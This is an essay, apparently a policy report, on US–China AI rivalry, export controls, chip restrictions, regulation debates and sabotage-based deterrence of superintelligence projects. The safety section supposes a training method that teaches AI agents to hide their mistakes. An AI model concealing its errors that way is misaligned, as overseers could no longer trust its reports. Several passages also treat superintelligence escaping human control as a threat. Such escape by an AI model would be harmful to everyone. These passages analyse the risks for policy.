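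The draft is much stricter about companies that try to leave China. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the sale in April 2026, and by August Manus was independent again. Rong thinks this case did much to shape the new rules.

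The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A temporary rule has applied since publication and will last until the final list takes effect. It requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. They must report the buyer, the destination, the purpose and the expected price. Beijing will therefore know who wants Chinese AI technology, and for what, before it decides how strictly to restrict its transfer.

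The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it has more to protect. That explanation is true but incomplete. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the draft to competition with Washington, and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the same ministry's protest that month over American measures against Chinese companies.

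In published answers to reporters, the ministry also offered "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. This is the clearest link so far between joining a bloc's institution and getting its technology. The ministry has not said what the support would include. Few governments will change their policy for simpler paperwork, but some will if only members can install China's best closed models.

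### American and European plans

The United States is also using access to its AI to gain partners. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the department launched the programme that October. A customer that buys the whole package needs Chinese suppliers less and will find it harder to switch to them later.

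In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI depends on. Japan, South Korea and Britain were early members, and India joined in February 2026. Chatham House calls it a "coalition of capabilities", in which governments trade economic benefits instead of relying on shared democratic values. It cites the AI scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks such a coalition might eventually become stronger than one built on values. It could also be easier to leave, because a member that joined for cheap chips might switch to another supplier if the price were lower.

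Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO requires a country to buy from only one side. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership of WAICO "a hedge" in the split between the United States and China. Many other countries will also want to hedge, and at present they can.

Europe wants to depend less on both powers. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, at a cost of about €30 billion, Xinhua reported from an EU summit in Dublin. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the biggest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. Most of the chips in European data centres will come from American designers and Taiwanese factories. Gigafactories would let European governments decide who may use the machines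 and where the data stays, but would not protect Europe if a seller refused to supply the next generation of chips.

Other "sovereign AI" plans have the same weakness. In October 2025 the American company Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 AI chips to South Korea's government and companies, partly so that the country could build its own models. Even if those models are excellent, South Korea will need American permission to replace the chips that run them.

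Europe once hoped to lead by writing rules that others would copy, as they had copied its privacy law. Chatham House reports that this "Brussels effect" has not appeared in AI. Countries that might have followed the EU's AI Act have turned away from strict regulation, worked through regional bodies or made their own deals with Washington and Beijing. The EU has also become more worried about competitiveness. A strong European model might have let other countries avoid choosing between the two powers' rules, so its weakness makes a two-way split a little more likely.

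### Do the powers agree anyway?

The best evidence against a world splitting into blocs is a University of Cambridge analysis of 1,041 policy documents, described in *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026). The documents span a decade and come from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. The analysis found that bodies with very different members arrived at the same priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and the use of AI in health care. The researchers had expected the institutions to divide along geopolitical lines.

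The methods differ even where the aims match. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific group APEC stresses having officials approve a system before it makes decisions. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turobov calls this "functional equivalence", meaning that governments can recognise each other's methods without identical rules if these methods protect people equally well. Turobov expects such agreement to last because it grew out of common problems rather than negotiation, so a change of president or a diplomatic quarrel cannot cancel it.

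The study is good evidence of what governments say they want, but much weaker evidence of what they will do together, because a policy document is easy to write and an organisation that works by consensus tends to publish what no member objects to. The shared priorities also barely address who may build superintelligence or how fast.

A shared aim can even drive countries apart. The US and Chinese governments both want to protect their citizens' data. Partly for that reason, the US Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the sale of the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and China's draft would ban the export of models trained on its most sensitive data. In a document study, the two governments would count as agreeing on data protection.

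*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reposted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, accepts that the world's technology is splitting into rival blocs. But it argues that the major powers increasingly worry about the same four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. Their remedies look similar too. South Korean law, a Chinese technical framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Governments increasingly want developers to test such models before release and report serious incidents afterwards, within about 72 hours in New York.

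These measures differ in force. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government up to 30 days with a new model before its release, and it expressly rejects compulsory licensing. The congressional bill was only a discussion draft. Biden's 2023 order, now revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. China's export draft uses the same figure to decide which models need permission to leave the country. The two powers can therefore agree on what counts as a dangerous model and still use that definition to keep their models from each other.

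Tests with the same name may also measure different things. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbots to avoid content that encourages "subversion of state power", which no American safety test would check for. In September 2025 an American government centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. Even if the findings were correct, Chinese officials were unlikely to accept a rival government's report as a neutral assessment.

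Agreement in practice would mean that an American regulator accepted the result of a Chinese test, or that a Chinese company's incident report reached American companies that might have the same flaw. The GCSP article gives no example of either, but it shows that much of the technical work for an agreement already exists. That work could save years if the politics improved, as earlier talks did for the nuclear test ban of 1963.

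### The invented treaty after 2032

When the hypothetical treaty lapses in June 2032, inspectors leave and both governments stop updating the list of declared data centres. Other countries notice little for a year. In 2033, the United States offers cheaper chips to governments that keep Chinese models out of their official networks. China responds by offering free models and engineers to countries that accept its safety certificates.

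A country of 60 million people, with no frontier AI of its own, takes the American offer because its biggest banks already use American software. Over the next three years, its hospitals, tax office and schools build their systems on American models. Its regulator copies the American tests because it has nobody to design its own. By 2036 the United States and China are on better terms, and a Chinese supplier offers the same service for $400 million less a year. But switching would cost $2.4 billion, because the country would have to rewrite its software, retrain its staff and recertify every hospital system. The savings would take six years to cover that cost, and few finance ministers would wait that long.

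If both suppliers had used compatible software and recognised each other's certificates, the change might have cost $600 million and paid for itself in 18 months. The country stays with its supplier because of everything it has built on top of the chips. The chips themselves matter less, because they wear out or become obsolete within several years and the country must buy new ones anyway.

In 2026 this last step has not gone far. A company can download a Chinese model from an American website and run it on American chips, and a business that rents a model over the internet can often switch to another within days. Switching chips is harder, because programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for Nvidia's. The split would become harder to reverse if governments banned foreign models from hospitals, banks and power grids, or if Beijing stopped exempting open models from its export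 rules.

### When do blocs race each other?

A bloc needs chips to compete in AI. If it depends on its rival for them, it has something to lose from a complete break, and the rival can be patient. If it has its own factories, neither restraint applies. American limits on chip sales to China also give Beijing a reason to build such factories. The years when those factories begin to produce competitive chips could be especially tense, because the leading bloc would see its advantage shrinking without knowing how fast.

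The winner's advantage matters even more. In the four-worlds model, a complete end to trade between the blocs could raise *W* enough to start a race, while a partial split might not. For rivals at parity with *C* = 1, the threshold is about 0.77, so a split that raises *W* from 0.70 to 0.75 does not start a race, but one that raises it to 0.80 does. These figures are only as reliable as the model, but they illustrate how a small further step can make a seemingly harmless partial split dangerous.

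Third countries that buy from both sides help to keep *W* down. Their companies can pass on products and knowledge, and the bloc that comes second in AI still has customers. During the Cold War, India built three large steelworks at about the same time, one with Soviet help, one with West German and one with British. The rivals competed by offering India better terms, which benefited India and threatened nobody. A power has an extra reason not to attack its rival or abandon all caution if doing so would lose it such customers.

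ASEAN countries are trying something similar with AI. Turobov describes them working with the United States on compatible standards, with China on its governance initiative and with India on skills and infrastructure, without committing to any of the three. They are also building up their cybersecurity, because a country that runs its power grid on one foreign supplier's AI gives that supplier leverage over its decisions.

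Competition for the same customers pushes companies to release products quickly, so an open market in third countries does not guarantee restraint. But customers who can choose between two suppliers can demand safety evidence from both, which customers tied to one supplier cannot do. On balance, commercial rivalry over Brazil or Indonesia is much less dangerous than two closed blocs that each believe the other is about to win everything.

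Third countries may struggle to stay open to both powers, because each power will suspect them of passing its secrets to the other. Moving to Singapore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. If both powers insist on exclusive deals, the blocs will have fewer customers in common and more reason to fear coming second. A race is therefore most likely when the two blocs have their own chips, a large prize for winning and hardly any shared customers. It is least likely when the blocs are separate and incompatible but have little reason to fear each other, as with Europe's television systems.

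### What a split does to safety

A split first damages the exchange of warnings about flaws in AI systems. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches agents to hide their mistakes. Any Chinese developers who use the method need to know. But a warning can reveal secrets, as with the incident channel, and a government that regards China as an enemy may forbid it. The flaw spreads more easily than the warning because open models still cross the border freely.

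Separate tests add cost and can leave gaps. A company that sells in both blocs must pass two sets of tests, which takes up the time of the few people who know how to test frontier systems, while a company that sells in only one bloc may never face the harder test. Joint work also suffers. The draft Chinese ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code exempts published papers, but it could make it risky for Chinese researchers to compare notes with foreigners on how well a model writes such code.

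A second, independent judge of safety can also be valuable. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The American regulator, which had certified it, waited until 13 March. China did not have to accept American reassurance, and it was right to ground the aircraft. But the two countries also had common accident procedures and could see the same evidence, whereas rival AI blocs might well have separate information.

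According to the Carnegie Endowment, a decentralised system also lets different groups work on several problems at once, small coalitions act before everyone agrees, and countries try out rules before writing them into a treaty. A mistake in a single worldwide rule would affect every country.

Rival systems can back each other up if users can switch between them. In July 2019 Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, failed for about six days. Most users hardly noticed because their phones also received signals from the American GPS. Governments had built rival systems out of mistrust, but manufacturers had made receivers that worked with several of them. Hospitals that could switch from an American AI model to a Chinese one during a failure would benefit in the same way, but they would lose this benefit if a split made the models incompatible.

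Whether two systems are safer than one depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each AI system has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure caused by a hidden fault. If the whole world uses one system, that is a 2% chance of failure everywhere at once. With two independent systems, the chance that both fail in the same year drops to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 4%. If a failure shuts down banks or hospitals, two systems are much better, because the unaffected half of the world can help the other half. If a superintelligence escapes human control, one failure may be enough to harm everybody, so having two systems nearly doubles the danger.

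The systems are also unlikely to be independent of each other. Developers in both countries read the same research papers, train on much of the same text from the internet and sometimes train on each other's outputs. If a country keeps a model from the other bloc as a backup, the backup may have the same fault as the model it replaces.

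## Does rivalry speed AI development up or hold it back?

Rivalry gives American companies and officials a reason to build AI faster and resist regulation, while American limits on chip sales slow down China, which is behind. The slowdown may not last far into the 2030s, because the limits also push China to make its own chips.

### The race argument

American politicians cite competition with China as a reason to spend more on AI. That argument helped persuade Congress to pass the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $53 billion for the chip industry. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. But most of the money for American AI is private. Investors put in $109 billion in 2024, and much of it would probably have come without the rivalry with China, because American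 companies also compete with each other.

The race argument has a clearer effect on regulation. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That year the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban on state regulation by 99 votes to 1, so the argument does not always succeed. Companies also use the argument. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could weaken national security.

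Rivalry can also undo a restriction already in force. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, an article from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The article says the US government blocked the model's export, then lifted the block for fear of losing its narrow lead over China.

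China has a milder version of the same argument. In July 2023 its regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, and Reuters called the final rules "far less onerous" than the draft. The rules still included security assessments and political censorship, which matter more to the Communist Party than moving a few months faster.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

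In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this reasoning the "regulation sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than safety rules would. He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause serious delay, and being first brings more security than careless development takes away.

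The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a mathematics test, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. Chinese companies clearly caught up quickly, though some of this narrowing is misleading, because two models that can both answer nearly every question will score about the same even if one is much more capable.

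Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time they needed for approval by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that better regulation can shorten delays, but a company with no regulator would be faster still. Some AI rules are also meant to cause delay, such as a law that makes developers wait until they understand a dangerous model.

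Whether being first makes a country safer depends on how large the winner's lead is. Abiri accepts that giving up regulation might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive, but expects rivals to gain the same capabilities within months. Meanwhile, weaker rules would help criminals use AI for cyberattacks and make it easier for small groups to build biological weapons. The argument is convincing for ordinary AI products but less so for superintelligence, because a few months could matter a lot once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

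### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Some of the companies that once used the race argument now want to slow down. On 12 September 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At the end of November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

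Amodei still accepts part of the race argument. He rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants to keep export controls while the United States works with China on safety. His plan therefore depends on the United States having a lead it can use for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then "cash in" part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American government might not use its lead for safety.

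The lead may also be too small. Suppose it is seven months, American companies build two much stronger models a year, and they lose 60 to 90 days on each. They would lose four to six months of progress a year, so the lead would disappear in 14 to 21 months if Chinese companies continued at full speed. That is close to the worst case, because engineers could keep working without the new model's help, and Chinese companies that copy American methods would have less to copy.

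According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that powerful companies shape for their own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. The charge is reasonable against requirements that only a rich company can afford, but it fits the waiting period poorly, because a delay that applies only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up.

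Sacks also objected in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Any one company can slow down without permission, but it may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to slow together could break competition law. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The difference between 14 days and 90 may roughly indicate how much longer a wait a company would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

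Other critics doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If he is right, the United States could safely wait longer than Amodei proposes.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The plan's chances may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

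### American chip controls

The main way in which rivalry holds back AI development is that the United States denies China chips. Its controls have grown since 2022, though "in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it:

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Tighter |
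| **November 2023** | Covers more chips, and Chinese-owned companies in any country | Tighter |
| **January 2025** | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips | None, because the government never enforced it |
| **April 2025** | Stops sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier rules | Tighter, until sales resumed that summer |
| **May 2025** | Says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser in practice |
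| **January 2026** | Considers sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| **May 2026** | Confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | Tighter |
| **November 2026** | Restricts the renting of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

Some of the reversals had large effects. Chip sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad had required licences since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but the May 2025 announcement left sellers unsure whether the requirement still applied. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips may have reached such companies over the following year, investingLive (2026) reported. By comparison, DeepSeek trained the model behind its breakthrough on about 2,000 chips. The May 2026 guidance stopped future sales but did not stop the use of chips already in place, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close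 the loophole*.

The H200 decision deliberately loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the policy of refusing almost every application. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the conditions, which include a 25% tariff, a volume cap and third-party testing.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November that is meant to end this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

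Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". One Nvidia H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Companies cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes another exemption, for systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

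The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so its effects on Chinese AI are not yet known.

### Compute and the capability gap

In May 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. That estimate is now 18 months old. Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, claimed in January 2026 that export controls had widened the gap.

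The controls explain only part of this difference. Private investment in AI was almost 12 times larger in the United States than in China in 2024, so American companies would probably have bought many more chips even without the controls. Chinese government spending makes up some of the investment gap, but nobody outside China knows how much. Since January 2026, some of the shortage has also been China's choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

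African Futures and Innovation puts the capability gap at seven months, or 2.7% in model performance, but does not name its source. The estimate is plausible for models the public can use. It may be too low for systems inside American laboratories, since companies do not release their strongest models immediately.

China's gap of seven months is small for a country with a tenth of America's compute. If compute were all that mattered, and the amount behind the best models grew fourfold each year, a country that always had a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind. China is much closer because its companies have found more efficient training methods, learned from American research and rented chips abroad. American compute is also split among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers, so no single American company has ten times as much as all of China.

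Chip controls have probably delayed China's AI development by some months, though no study has separated their effect from that of lower investment. People who argue that the controls fail usually cite DeepSeek, whose model matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025 after the company spent about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. But the $6 million covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek used H800 chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China until late 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

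### Chips made in China

Critics say the controls will eventually backfire by forcing China to make its own chips. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars without stopping Chinese companies from keeping pace. He points to DeepSeek and to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But more patents don't necessarily lead to more chips, and Bessent still thinks China is many years behind.

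China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and had spent heavily on it since 2014. Its technology companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better, but US export controls gave them a commercial reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. The poor demand for Nvidia's H200s suggests that the United States cannot easily reverse this by selling to China again.

The effect of the controls could therefore change over time. They slow China while its factories are behind. If those factories become competitive in the early 2030s, China will be able to train whatever it likes, and the United States will have lost something it could have offered in negotiations. The controls would then have delayed China by several years, and the value of that delay would depend on whether anyone used it to make AI safer.

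### Secrecy, state control and fear of provocation

Rivalry can also slow development by making researchers keep their ideas secret. In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and developers everywhere built on it. A company that made a similar discovery today would have good reasons to hide it. Hiding it would slow competitors at home as well as in China, since each would have to discover the idea independently.

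Secrecy is still far from complete. Developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large models that others can adapt) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% a year earlier. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had first degrees from China, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. The American rule of November 2026 even removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights. Secrecy also does serious harm, because it hides safety research and makes public debate harder. Triolo warns that even American allies may not know how close the leading laboratories are to AGI.

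Governments that see AI as vital to their power have more reason to control the companies that build it, and that control can slow the companies down. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 for a security assessment. They soon became quicker, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services. State control can also speed work up. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in three years because the US government could give it almost unlimited money and scientists.

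A government might also hold back for fear of provoking its rival, though in the best recent example this may have helped the rival's AI development. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, allegedly passed advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of provocation helped chips reach China. That fear has not yet led either government to slow its own AI development, though a credible threat of sabotage might.

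### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They distrust talk of a race partly because much of the lobbying behind it comes from American technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from policies that help them compete. Other industries have exaggerated foreign threats for the same reason.

China's official plans support the view that it is not in a desperate race to superintelligence. In August 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are goals for spreading AI through the economy, and a country could meet them with systems well below superintelligence. China has also let its companies give away their best models and left Nvidia's H200 chips unsold, which a state in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

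Some evidence points the other way. In 2018 Xi told officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, publicly described a path to artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek has long said its aim is AGI.

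Some Chinese companies are trying to build superintelligence, while the state is mainly trying to spread AI and end its dependence on foreign chips. The evidence does not show what Beijing would do if it had enough compute, because a country that lacks the means to race behaves much like one that does not want to. A better test will come when Chinese factories can make competitive chips in large numbers. The government will be racing if it then directs most of those chips to one or two laboratories and stops those laboratories from publishing.

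### Which effect is stronger?

At present rivalry probably speeds up the frontier more than it slows it, because the controls restrict China, which is behind, while American companies set the pace. The effect is easy to exaggerate. An American laboratory's closest competitors are other American laboratories, so it would still hurry if China had no AI industry.

Rivalry matters more when someone proposes slowing AI development. Without competition from China, Amodei would lose his strongest reason for rejecting a pause, and opponents of regulation would lose one of their best arguments. If AI progress frightened most Americans into wanting a halt, fear of China could be the main thing preventing one.

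### Could rivalry make the world safer?

African Futures and Innovation argues that the United States and China both have to accept any worldwide rules on AI, and that parity between them is "likely a prerequisite" for such rules. It bases this on nuclear history. The United States used nuclear weapons when no other country had them, and after the Soviet Union caught up, the two powers built a system to limit their spread.

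The United States and the Soviet Union showed nuclear restraint before they reached parity. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads, yet neither country used them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also came before parity. Parity more plausibly helped the two countries agree to limit their own long-range missiles, since the first treaty to do so came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. China likewise refuses to discuss nuclear cuts while its arsenal is much smaller. Both cases suggest that China may accept limits on AI more readily as an equal.

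Getting to parity could still be dangerous, because in the four-worlds model a shrinking lead can start a race before the two countries are level. A seven-month gap is also not close to parity when AI is advancing quickly.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a superintelligence that escaped human control could cause a catastrophe without any government deciding to use it. Fear of retaliation could keep warheads unused because someone has to launch them.

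## Could the threat of sabotage keep rivals in balance?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, could plausibly slow a race by months or years. It would be unreliable for longer than that, because each government would have to guess when its rival had gone too far, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

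Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the idea after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

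### How the threat would work

The argument is that a state behind in the AI race would rather damage the leader's project than wait, because superintelligence threatens its survival whether or not the leader can control it. If the leader loses control, everyone is in danger. If the leader keeps control, the lagging state may face weapons it cannot resist, and it cannot hold the leader to a promise of good behaviour. The lagging state could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

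The leader can foresee all this. An expensive bid for superintelligence is less attractive if it will probably fail, so the leader may prefer to advance slowly enough not to alarm its rival. The laggard would have the same reason to hold back if it ever got ahead.

A small change to the four-worlds model shows why the threat might work. Suppose two evenly matched rivals, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, each expect sabotage to halve the boost they would get from racing alone. Mutual restraint then becomes possible when the harm from losing control, *C*, reaches 0.76, down from 1.59, so rivals with *C* = 1 move from Preemption to Trust. This calculation assumes that sabotage never leads to war.

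Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several ways to make the arrangement more stable. Governments would tell each other which activities they would respond to, and how they would escalate if the activity continued. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying the data centres and would let rivals see more of what happens inside, eventually through agreed inspections.

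A state may be safer leaving its data centres exposed, despite their value, because moving them deep underground would look like preparation for a breakout. Its rival would then have a reason to attack before the move was complete.

The paper both predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that they preserve the conditions for it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper blurred the two, and a defender who replied under their essay agreed that it could have been clearer. The difference matters because the prediction could come true in a dangerous form, with states sabotaging each other without ever agreeing on warnings or limits.

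### What deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence has several features that a threat against AI projects would have to reproduce or replace:

| What deterrence needs | Against a nuclear attack | Against a bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeing the danger** | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Satellites can find data centres but cannot show what the models inside can do |
| **A clear line** | A launch is unmistakable | AI takes over AI research gradually |
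| **A response that works** | No defence can stop a large retaliatory strike | Sabotage may only delay the project |
| **A threat that rivals believe** | A country would plausibly avenge its cities | A country might not risk war over a suspicion |
| **Retaliation both sides can survive** | Unnecessary, because neither side expects to carry out the threat | Essential, because a state may have to carry out the threat |

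### Seeing the rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. It points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A spy who stole a developer's forecasts could therefore be misled by them.

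Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get in. Such access probably gives the major powers a fair idea of each other's plans and recent results. It is less useful for judging whether a new method will lead to superintelligence in three months or not at all, which a government would need to know before attacking.

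The MAIM proposal predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary spying and develop into a system of inspection. This is possible, but the early years would be the most dangerous, because states would be making threats when their information was poorest.

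### Drawing a line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Abecassis thinks a response at that point might come too late, because the recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time at months to years.

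Even if they are right about the timing, a state can approach the line in small steps. Suppose AI does 60% of a laboratory's research one year, 75% the next and 90% the year after. A rival would struggle to say which increase justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precisely defined red line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no state has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a blackout caused by a cyberattack would be obvious and the victim would only have to decide how to respond, while a state watching a rival's AI research must first decide whether anything has happened.

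Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily and would have years to react. But such a line would also hold back useful AI, so states would give up much more by respecting it.

### Would sabotage stop a project?

Present-day AI development is vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile, and protecting all this would take time and money that developers would rather spend on AI.

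The critics doubt that vulnerability to sabotage is enough to keep rivals in balance. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version if someone tampers with it. Abecassis also gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment machines in Iran but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls an objection he made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

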